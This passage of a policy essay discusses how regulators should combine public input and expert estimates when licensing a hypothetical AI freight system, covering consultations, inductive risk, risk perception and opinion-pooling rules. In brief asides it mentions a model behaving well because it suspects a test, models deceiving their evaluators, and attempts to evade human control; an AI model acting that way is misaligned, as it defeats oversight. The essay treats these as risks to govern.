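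Research on campaign messages is a harder case. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) studied how to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. The researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which were most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though adults under 25 ranked them fourth of the six. The scores are relative, so the lowest-scoring theme may still have persuaded some people. The researchers explain the results partly by suggesting that people engage less with dangers for which they have no personal reference point, which is the difficulty with any imperceptible risk.

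Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday harms to build support for rules that would reduce AI's risks more generally. Warning people of job losses they have good reason to fear is not dishonest. But they also recommend using the availability heuristic. They discuss a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and note that such a story can make people think these deaths are more common than they are. To the extent that a message works for that reason, telling the audience the real frequency would weaken it, so it would fail the test. The same would be true of an advertisement for a company's research system that used the story of one cured child.

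Campaigns like this can also mislead a regulator who reads the results carelessly. If 100,000 people sign a petition for strict AI rules after seeing messages about their jobs, the petition is evidence that they worry about their jobs, but not much evidence of what chance of a catastrophe they would accept.

The advisory committee that checks a deliberative poll's briefing works best if its members include people who want opposite outcomes, since each side will look for what the other has left out. The committee also needs the evidence in time, because participants can miss late evidence even if nobody hides it. A House of Commons committee complained that the scientific and economic reviews meant to inform *GM Nation?* came out too late, according to *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003).

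Giving opposing views equal space can mislead participants. If 19 out of 20 specialists thought a safety test was sound, a briefing that gave each side one page would make the question look open. Organisers should state in the briefing how many specialists hold each view and how those specialists were chosen. They can also test whether speaking order matters by varying whether groups hear an optimistic or a pessimistic specialist first. If groups that hear the optimist first approve a licence much more often than the others, both the order and the arguments are affecting their decisions.

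### Listening, and showing it

Officials can undo all these precautions. They can quote only the comments they like, treat a large response as a mandate when it agrees with them and as a campaign when it doesn't, or decide before anyone has replied. Some participants in *GM Nation?* suspected that the government had already decided.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how three governments handled public comments on AI.

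| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Openly available AI models | National AI roadmap |
| Time to respond | Two months | Five weeks | Just over a week |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of those published) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| What officials reported | Main concerns and planned measures | That they had "listened to concerns" | That comments had "improved" the roadmap |

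Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three had been truly responsive. The case is strongest for Colombia, which published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no changes marked. The science ministry told Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used them, but nobody outside the ministry can tell whether they did.

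Their verdict on Australia seems too harsh. By their own account, the government set out what people had said and what it would do, replied to points from both the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual, and created a temporary expert group in response to calls for specialist oversight. They also expect a responsive government to change its policy, which is a questionable standard when respondents are few and self-selected. A government that reads 73 comments, most of them from academics, and keeps its plan may have good reasons, which it should explain.

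Publishing those reasons is the best safeguard at this stage, and it works better if officials commit in advance. Before surveying anyone, a regulator could announce which questions residents' answers will inform and which results it will publish. That would make it much harder to report only the flattering results. Afterwards, it could list the main arguments it received, say which it accepted, and explain why it rejected the others. Officials can still invent respectable reasons for a decision they made on other grounds, but critics can compare those reasons with the evidence.

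That comparison is possible only if the comments are public too. Aaronson and Moreno chose their three countries partly because each had published the comments it received. In Southern California, reporters used public records requests to find out where the 20,000 emails came from. The agency would not comment on whether the emails had influenced the board. A written explanation from each of the seven members who voted against the rules would have given the public something to check.

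## Which questions lay people and experts should each answer

A regulator that promises to use residents' answers must first decide what to ask them. The standard proposal is for experts to settle the facts, such as how likely a system is to fail, and for the public to settle society's aims and how much risk is acceptable. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* says that experts tell us what is possible and public deliberation tells us what is desirable.

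In the licensing case, this would spare residents from guessing the chance of a catastrophe and stop specialists from deciding what risk other people should bear. It works less well for questions that mix facts with values, which are more common than the proposal suggests.

### Choosing the destination

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed the proposal in the most detail. In his version, citizens have an equal say in choosing society's aims and the trade-offs between them. Politicians, officials and experts then work out how to achieve those aims, much as a taxi driver picks the route once the passenger has named the destination.

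Citizens may not notice if experts pursue the wrong aim or choose a poor method, whereas a taxi passenger can see whether the car has arrived. Christiano relies on people with overlapping knowledge to catch these errors. A health official who couldn't run a toxicology study may still know enough to notice that most toxicologists reject a claim, and a politician may know enough to question the official. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, classes this approach as "reliability democracy", Alvin Goldman's term for the view that democratic procedures should tend to produce correct decisions as well as fair ones. Christiano doesn't conclude that experts should have more votes, partly because people have no agreed way to identify experts on moral questions.

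The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher applies a similar idea to research. In what he calls *well-ordered science*, the right priorities are those that people with different preferences would reach after scientists had tutored them and they had taken one another's preferences seriously. According to *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, these imagined people would decide which projects to fund, what moral limits to place on research, and how to apply the results. Henry Richardson notes in a review that Kitcher rejects two extremes, science governed only by its own standards and "vulgar democracy", meaning majority rule by people who know nothing about the subject.

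Nobody can be sure how the ideal conversation would end, because it can't be held. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013) argues that we have no good reason to judge science by this ideal. A regulator could also abuse the idea by claiming to know what informed residents would want without asking any. A deliberative poll is a rough substitute that does ask real people, though a weekend of briefings will not turn them into ideal participants.

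### Setting a pass mark

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) raised a problem for any plan to leave the facts entirely to experts. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

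An AI safety test has the same problem. Suppose a test gives each system a danger score from 0 to 100, and the regulator must choose the highest score that passes. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe.

| Highest score that passes | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 270 |
| 40 | 25 | 135 |
| 60 | 40 | 45 |

Raising the limit from 20 to 40 approves 135 more safe systems and 15 more dangerous ones, a ratio of nine to one. Raising it from 40 to 60 approves another 90 safe systems and 15 dangerous ones, or six to one. Of these three limits, 20 is therefore best if approving a dangerous system is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, 40 is best if it is between six and nine times as bad, and 60 is best if it is less than six times as bad. Even the strictest limit approves 10 dangerous systems along with 630 safe ones,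 so anyone who thinks approving a dangerous system is more than 63 times as bad should reject every system until there is a better test.

Engineers can try to estimate the numbers in the table, although this is hard for AI because nobody has a collection of 100 systems that would cause a catastrophe. But they can't determine by experiment how much worse one error is than the other. The public should answer that question, and residents can do so without knowing how the test works.

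Designers of safety tests already make such choices. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark whose automated evaluators are designed mainly to avoid classing unsafe responses as safe. The benchmark also gives each system one overall grade, to help people without technical training decide whether to release or buy it. Grades are set relative to the best systems available today, so a good grade means that a system is safe by current standards, which may not be high enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns, however, that overly cautious evaluators risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

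### Why reporting a probability is not enough

Specialists may have to make value judgments even if they only report probabilities and let the regulator decide what to do about them. Rudner argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1% has accepted the claim that it is 0.1%, and so has already judged the evidence good enough. This isn't very convincing, because a scientist can also report how uncertain that figure is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because they have to put their results in a form that policymakers can use. For example, a specialist who thinks the chance of a catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, but has to report a single figure, must decide whether to lean high or low.

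A stronger argument is that value judgements enter long before anyone calculates a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas traces them through research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years, and regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and all three counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they took a majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review.

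A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and one who counts them all as cancer will raise false alarms. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep this choice from biasing the comparison, but the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

The results also depended on assumptions about whether dioxin has a safe dose. The lowest dose caused no detectable increase in tumours, but with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Regulators who saw only a final risk estimate could not have known how much it depended on that assumption.

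AI testers also face borderline cases. For example, a model might generate a comment that it is probably being tested and then behave perfectly. Testers would disagree about whether to record this as a pass or as possible deception.

Douglas thinks values matter only in deciding how much evidence to demand, not in showing whether a claim is true. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no evidence that it is. Brian MacGillivray has argued that risk assessors should still aim only at accuracy and leave value judgements to a separate, explicit analysis of the decision. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply that scientists face trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

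MacGillivray's ideal is still worth pursuing within its limits. Testers could count the borderline cases both strictly and leniently and publish both results. If the system passes under both counts, those cases don't affect the outcome. If it passes only under the lenient count, the regulator can use the public's view of which error is worse to decide between them.

### What the sheep farmers knew

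The standard proposal also assumes that experts know the relevant facts. The sociologist Brian Wynne challenged this in a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills, and the government banned the sale of sheep from the affected areas. Officials said the ban would last about three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

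The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which keep plants from absorbing caesium. In the peaty soil of the hills, the grass kept taking up caesium and the sheep kept eating the grass. The farmers had not known this either, but they did know about hill farming. When officials suggested feeding the sheep straw, farmers said hill sheep would not eat it. When scientists penned sheep on small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

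In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans accept the story but dispute the lesson usually drawn from it. In their view, the farmers were experts without formal qualifications, who knew about hill sheep from long practice. Members of the public without that experience would have had nothing to add. The case therefore shows that officials failed to recognise some of the experts, and it does not support asking the general public technical questions.

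Collins and Evans are right, and their point improves the standard proposal. Factual questions should go to whoever has relevant knowledge, with or without a degree. In the licensing case, hospital pharmacists know how often busy staff override a computer's warning, and freight dispatchers know what happens at a port when an order makes no sense. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of a catastrophe without asking them may get those steps wrong. But no lay group has knowledge comparable to the farmers' about how likely the system is to escape human control.

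Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans assumed everyone agreed on what the question was. Officials treated the problem as one of caesium levels after Chernobyl, but many farmers also wanted to know whether some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and whether the authorities were being honest about it.

### Deaths per ton or deaths per miner

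The choice of what to measure can decide the answer before the research begins. Slovic often illustrates this with American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner, because machines let fewer miners dig more coal. Both figures are accurate, so whether mining became safer depends on whether the aim was to produce coal or to protect miners. A guide to risk communication from the US National Academies recommends asking whether scientists' definitions of words like "risk" and "benefit" have already settled part of the policy.

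In the licensing case, the regulator's threshold of 10,000 deaths excludes an accident that kills 9,000. It also excludes passive loss of control, in which nobody dies but people might slowly forget how to move food around the country without the system. Specialists could therefore answer the regulator's question correctly without telling residents anything about the outcome that worries them most.

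Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have already taken over decisions about how much risk society should bear, citing an arms race and speculative threats to human existence. They would hold AI in military and other safety-critical uses to established limits, such as those the nuclear industry developed during the Cold War. They describe those limits as accepted by society, but many lay people in the early psychometric studies considered nuclear power the riskiest technology on the list, so public acceptance was hardly settled.

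Their complaint does fit some proposals. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that an AI model presents an intolerable risk if it can "substantially and persistently" deceive the people evaluating it. Specialists are the right people to explain why such a model would be dangerous, but calling that danger intolerable is a value judgement, even if most residents would agree with it. Somebody also has to decide how much deception is "substantial".

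Every consultation has to frame its questions somehow. The best remedy is to ask residents which outcomes they care about before specialists start work, and to have specialists report more than one measure. If the system looks safer than the alternative by every measure, the choice of measure doesn't matter much.

### Blunders or values

Residents and experts often rank risks differently even when the question is clear. Legal scholars have disagreed for decades about whether a regulator should correct those differences or respect them.

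Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, made a strong case for correcting lay judgements of risk in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1995), first published in 1993. Todd Zubler's review (1994) summarises the book's evidence. One American rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life saved, or 42,000 times as much. In a 1990 study by the EPA's science advisers, the public was very worried about industrial pollution of rivers and hardly worried about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, while the experts ranked radon as the greater risk.

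Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which public alarm pushes Congress to pass hasty laws, the laws work badly, and the public becomes more alarmed. He proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across government. Senator Joe Biden called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer defended the idea by arguing that voters could more easily control a few published criteria than thousands of scattered decisions.

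Some of Breyer's examples point to failures by officials. At a waste dump in New Hampshire, $9.3 million was spent making the soil clean enough for children to eat some on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer attributed such cases to "tunnel vision" among regulators, and it isn't obvious that more insulated regulators would have less of it.

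Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that people misjudge risks because they rely on the availability heuristic, tend to ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is, and become more extreme through group discussion. He therefore wanted politically insulated experts to regulate risk using cost-benefit analysis.

Slovic had long defended lay people's broader idea of risk, which includes whether those exposed agreed to the danger, can control it, and get a fair share of the benefits. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, added that people's views on risk express their idea of a good society. Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, gives gun control as an example. He says people who value equality and solidarity support it largely because they dislike what guns stand for, and less because they have calculated that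 it saves lives. Experts may know more about the number of deaths, but they have no special ability to say which idea of society the law should express. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) adds that Sunstein's account can't explain why so many arguments about risk, such as those over climate change and nuclear power, divide the public.

Sunstein replied that letting values shape beliefs about facts is itself a way of making mistakes. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views as errors.

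Sunstein is right about the facts. Someone who believes a reactor is leaking because they dislike the company that runs it is wrong if it isn't leaking, however admirable their values are. But they may have a good reason for the dislike, such as the company's record of hiding accidents, and that reason remains after the belief is corrected. A regulator can separate the belief from the reason by asking questions that assume the experts' figures are correct. Someone who fears river pollution more than radon because they think pollution kills more people should change their mind if the figures show otherwise. But if they still object more to the pollution because a factory is imposing it on them, while radon comes from the ground, they have made no factual mistake.

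Kahan also had doubts about his own position, because some people want harsh laws mainly to mark others as deviant, and a liberal state shouldn't help them. Cost-benefit analysis might reduce conflict by hiding these disputes behind neutral language, but he was "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether that was a good enough reason to prefer it. The problem is smaller for objections about consent, control and fairness, because people with different ideas of society can recognise them. A regulator could meet some of these objections through licence conditions, such as compensation for anyone the system harms or a way to run freight manually, without taking sides in a culture war.

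### People who cannot be consulted yet

A catastrophe within ten years would mostly kill people who are alive now, but passive loss of control could mostly harm people not yet born, who can't vote, complain or take a company to court. Living voters have some reason to take the benefits and leave the harms to later generations. The usual answer is to appoint proxies for those generations. Wales, for example, has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews how far they consider the long term.

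Japanese researchers in a movement called Future Design have tested a simpler kind of proxy. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues had small groups choose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for later groups. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose to leave more, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for the later groups. The town of Yahaba has used the method for real planning, with some residents discussing its future as if they were living there in 2060.

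Doubling the share of generous choices is a large effect for such a simple change. Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, though a regulator would also want proxies to take the role seriously. A bigger difficulty is that everyone in the experiment knew which option was better for later groups, whereas nobody knows this about the AI licence. Refusing it could deprive later generations of medicines, and granting it could leave them dependent on a system they can't switch off. Being told to speak for those generations doesn't tell proxies which choice would be better for them, so two conscientious proxies could disagree completely.

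If the catastrophe were extinction, many of the people a proxy represents would never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong anyone, and the proxy can't settle this by role-play.

Proxies can still usefully ask which choices later people could undo. DemNext quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's advice to "leave the people of the future a free hand". A later government can grant a licence that the current one refuses, but it may not be able to rebuild a freight network that has lost all its human dispatchers. This is some reason for caution, though delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a medicine.

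### Sorting the licensing questions

The blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks by how well they suit an assembly. Assemblies are well suited to saying what society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing after an incident whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to working out what caused a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. They are too slow to manage an emergency, but they can set limits in advance on what officials may do in one.

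The table applies this to the licensing case and adds the questions about measurement and testing.

| Question | Who should answer it | What others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms should count? | The public, with proxies for future people | Specialists describe harms that residents may not have thought of |
| How likely is each harm? | Specialists | Pharmacists, dispatchers and others check the assumptions about their work |
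| What chance of each harm is acceptable for these benefits? | The public | Specialists explain the benefits and the alternatives |
| Where should the safety test's pass mark be? | Both | Specialists estimate the error rates, and the public says which error is worse |
| What may officials do in an emergency? | Both, before the system starts work | The public sets limits, and specialists say which measures would work |
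| What caused an incident? | Specialists | Staff who were there report what they saw |
| Did the company and the regulator act properly? | The public | Specialists supply the diagnosis |

Specialists should estimate likelihood because residents' guesses would be worse, though the specialists' forecasts may still be unreliable. The public also depends on specialists when reviewing a company's conduct. If company engineers write the only diagnosis of an incident, an assembly can't tell whether the company acted properly, so it needs an independent diagnosis.

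Xiyue's main example suggests that the division between lay and expert questions should not be too strict. Before France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met in 2019 and 2020, the government set a target for cutting emissions. The convention's 150 randomly selected members proposed ways to reach it fairly, a task the standard proposal would leave to experts. Lay people can suggest means as well as aims, provided that specialists then check whether the suggestions would work.

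Emergency limits will need the most careful wording. Suppose an assembly decides that officials may shut down the freight system for up to three days without asking parliament, and must shut it down after any serious attempt to evade human control. Specialists would have to decide, perhaps within an hour, whether some odd behaviour was a serious attempt. Because they would be setting that threshold under pressure, the assembly should also tell them in advance whether it would rather they mistakenly stopped food deliveries over a false alarm or left a dangerous system running.

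## Pooling estimates of how likely a harm is

The specialists in the licensing case disagree by a factor of twenty about how likely a catastrophe is, so leaving the question to them doesn't give the regulator a single figure. To get one, the regulator has to *pool* their estimates, which means combining them by a rule. It must choose the rule and decide whose estimates to include.

### Whether residents' estimates belong in the pool

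*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) distinguishes two aims for pooling estimates. If the aim is to represent everyone fairly, everyone may need equal weight, but if it is to reflect the evidence, more competent people should get more weight.

Fairness is a strong reason to give residents a say in the licensing decision, but a much weaker reason to give them a say in estimating the probability of harm, because giving everyone's estimate equal weight does not make the system any safer.

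If the aim is accuracy, an estimate is worth adding when it draws on evidence the others lack. Suppose a claim starts at a 50% probability, and two people independently find different evidence, each of which would lower it to 25% on its own. Each person's evidence favours the claim being false by 3 to 1, so together the evidence favours this by 9 to 1, and the probability should fall to 10%, below either person's estimate. Residents rarely have separate evidence about AI escaping human control, because most of what they know comes from news that specialists have also seen.

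The regulator should therefore keep residents' estimates of the overall chance of harm out of the pool and publish them alongside it, where they can help explain why people support or oppose the licence. People who know one step from their own work, such as hospital pharmacists, should contribute estimates of how likely that step is.

### Three rules and one changed answer

Suppose *n* people give estimates *p*₁ to *pₙ*, with weights *w*₁ to *wₙ* that add up to 1. The three commonest rules are:

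- Weighted average = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*
- Geometric mean = *p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × … × *pₙ*^*wₙ*
- Median = the middle estimate when all are in order, or the average of the middle two

With equal weights, the geometric mean of *n* estimates is the *n*th root of their product. Strictly, the chances of harm and no harm should then be rescaled to add up to 100%, but this makes little difference when the estimates are small.

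In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 estimates, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. College graduates put it at either 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on the answer format.

| Rule, with equal weights | Graduates say 2% | Graduates say 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Geometric mean | 1.3% | 0.016% |
| Median | 2% | 0.38% |

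The average depends on differences between estimates, so when the graduates' answer fell by 2 percentage points, the average fell by a third of that, or about 0.7 points. Even an answer of zero would not have lowered the average noticeably further.

The geometric mean depends on ratios. The graduates' answer fell by a factor of 600,000, so the pooled figure fell by a factor of about 84, the cube root of 600,000. For a population of eight billion, this reduces expected deaths from 105 million to 1.2 million. If the graduates had only a tenth of the weight and the rest were split equally, the change of format would still cut the geometric mean from 1.1% to 0.3%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were.

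### Average or geometric mean

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging probabilities when one expert is right and nobody knows which. It opposes averaging log odds, which for a yes-or-no event is the same as taking the rescaled geometric mean. Suppose one specialist in the licensing case says 0.1% and another says 2%. If a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is 10 lives if the first is right and 200 if the second is. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is 105 lives, which matches the average of 1.05%. The geometric mean, 0.45%, would give only 45.

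The geometric mean also depends on how the regulator divides up the harm. Suppose two specialists both put the total chance of a catastrophe at 1%. One assigns 0.9% to weapons and 0.1% to loss of control, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their totals gives 1%, but pooling each cause separately and adding the results gives 0.3% + 0.3% = 0.6%. A company that wanted a lower figure could ask for more categories. The arithmetic mean gives 1% either way.

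However, the average depends on whether people learn of new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose the company has a bad test result that is 100 times as likely to come from a system that would cause a catastrophe as from one that wouldn't. If it releases the result before the two specialists answer, they should raise their estimates from 2% and 0.1% to 67% and 9%, which average 38%. If it waits until the regulator has averaged the original estimates, the regulator should raise 1.05% to 51%. The rescaled geometric mean gives 31% in both cases. Dietrich and List count this as a reason to use geometric pooling when everyone has the same information, because nobody can then change the pooled estimate by choosing when to disclose evidence.

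Experience with ordinary forecasts provides some evidence against the argument in the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*. A commenter on the post replied that medians and averaged log odds consistently beat averaged probabilities on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site. But the answers to those questions become known, and forecasters get feedback on them, so they provide little evidence about how to treat an estimate of 1 in 30 million for an event that has never happened.

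### When a majority beats its members

A large group of residents might be reliable even if each resident is not. The best-known argument for this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. If every member of a group has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their answers are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

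Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

P(majority right) = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

If each person independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of three is then right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

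Independence is also hard to satisfy. Residents who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they read the same story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that such common causes usually make people right or wrong together. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that common causes affect many expert panels in the same way.

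Suppose news coverage of an AI system is sound 70% of the time. Each resident has an 80% chance of judging correctly when the coverage is sound, but only a 20% chance when it misleads. Overall, each resident is right 62% of the time, which is above the 50% threshold in Condorcet's jury theorem. But the majority of a very large group will almost always be right when the coverage is sound and wrong when it misleads, so the majority's accuracy levels off at 70%.

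Two surveys of graduates give direct evidence that a lay majority can be wrong about AI catastrophe. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in the other. Most respondents therefore put the chance above 0.1% in one survey but not in the other, so the majority was wrong in one of them.

Adding less reliable people can also make a good panel worse. If three independent specialists are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. Adding two residents who are each right 55% of the time lowers that to 85%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that organisers often don't know who is less competent, which is a reason to be slow to exclude anyone. It also justifies recruiting specialists widely, including people without formal qualifications, but it doesn't make residents' guesses informative.

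### What disagreement adds

Another argument for a wide pool is that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The social scientist Scott Page expresses this as an identity:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Here *crowd error* is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth. *Average individual error* is the average of each person's squared distance from the truth, and *diversity* is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. With guesses *s*₁ to *sₙ*, their average *c* and the truth *θ*, the identity is:

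(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*sᵢ* − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*sᵢ* − *c*)²

Suppose three people guess that a freight system will misroute 6, 12 and 15 shipments in a trial, and it misroutes 10. Their average guess is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, all larger than the crowd's. They average 15, and the diversity of the guesses is 14.

Now suppose the third person guesses 24 instead. Diversity rises from 14 to 56, but the average individual error rises from 15 to 72, so the crowd error rises from 1 to 16. The person who guessed 12 is now more accurate than the crowd.

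The identity is always true, but it doesn't show that adding diversity makes a crowd more accurate, because a guess that increases diversity usually changes the average individual error too. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only that the crowd's error is no larger than the average individual error. It gives a regulator who can identify a better-than-average forecaster no reason to prefer the crowd. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* similarly argues against using the identity to justify deferring to the average opinion.

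The political theorist Hélène Landemore draws a much stronger conclusion from related work by Page and the economist Lu Hong. She argues that including everyone is the easiest way to get diverse thinking, and that one more uninformed voice would at most delay a discussion, because deliberation filters out bad reasoning. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) replies that the mathematics assumes a certain level of ability, and that people without that ability can leave a group stuck on a bad answer. This objection is convincing for probability estimates, since a pooling rule filters nothing out by itself, but it doesn't count against including residents in a discussion, where others can question their reasons.

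The identity also depends on measuring error in squared differences, which suits counts of shipments better than tiny probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a harm is 1 in a million, and two people estimate it at 1 in a million and 1 in 100. Their average is about 1 in 200, which is too high by a factor of 5,000. Measured in factors of ten, the two people are off by 0 and 4, or 2 on average, but the average of their probabilities is off by 3.7, which is worse.

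### One exaggerated answer

People who know how the regulator will pool their answers may also change them to get the result they want. Suppose five specialists believe the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The most worried could report 20% to block the licence, or the least worried could report 1 in a billion to help get it approved.

| Answers | Average | Geometric mean | Median |
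|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.76% | 0.46% | 0.5% |
| 2% becomes 20% | 4.4% | 0.72% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% becomes 1 in a billion | 0.74% | 0.029% | 0.5% |

An opponent of the licence can distort the pooled estimate most if the regulator uses the average, while a supporter can distort it most if the regulator uses the geometric mean. Neither can move the median by exaggerating an estimate that is already on their side of it. If the specialist in the middle reported 20% instead of 0.5%, the median would rise only to 1%, the next estimate up.

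In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton wrote that he preferred the median because the average gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness. He had studied a competition at a livestock fair to guess what an ox would weigh once butchered. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. However, the competitors could see the ox, and many knew about cattle.

The drawback of the median is that it treats an honest estimate of 20% the same as a strategic one. If one specialist has found a serious fault that the others missed, the median will barely change. The regulator should therefore let specialists see one another's reasons before they give a final figure, as in a Delphi study. The median is also less stable in a very small pool. When the graduates changed their answer in the earlier example, the median of the three groups fell from 2% to 0.38%.

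### Weights from test questions

The regulator could give more weight to specialists who judge uncertainty well. The best-known way to do this is the Classical Model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how it works.

1. The organisers write *seed questions*, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts don't. Ideally these ask for predictions in the same field as the real questions. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15.
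2. For each question, experts give a best guess and a range. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above it.
3. The organisers calculate each expert's *calibration*. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% between its bottom and the best guess, 45% between the best guess and its top, and 5% above it. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would miss this pattern by at least as much through chance alone.
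4. They also calculate *information*, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability on fewer values instead of spreading it evenly.
5. They multiply the two scores, give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scale the remaining weights to add up to 1.

The table shows three experts who answered ten seed questions, with invented information scores and a cutoff of 0.05.

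| | True answers below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, above it | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 59% |
| Expert B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Expert C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

Expert C gave the most informative ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside them. Such overconfidence is common. In older studies, 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The difference between A's and B's scores means much less. Hanea and Nane give an example in which an expert gets B's score instead of A's only because four best guesses were exactly right, and the method counts an answer that matches the best guess in the lower part of the range.

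Among 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, performance weights gave clearly better calibration than equal weights in 51%, about the same in 41% and worse in 8%. That comparison favors performance weights because it used the same questions to set and judge them, although Hanea and Nane say that tests on separate questions agree with it. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that taking the median of an equally weighted combination of experts' full distributions improved predictions by 29% over averaging their best guesses. Performance weights raised the improvement to 43%, so equal weights achieved about two-thirds of the gain.

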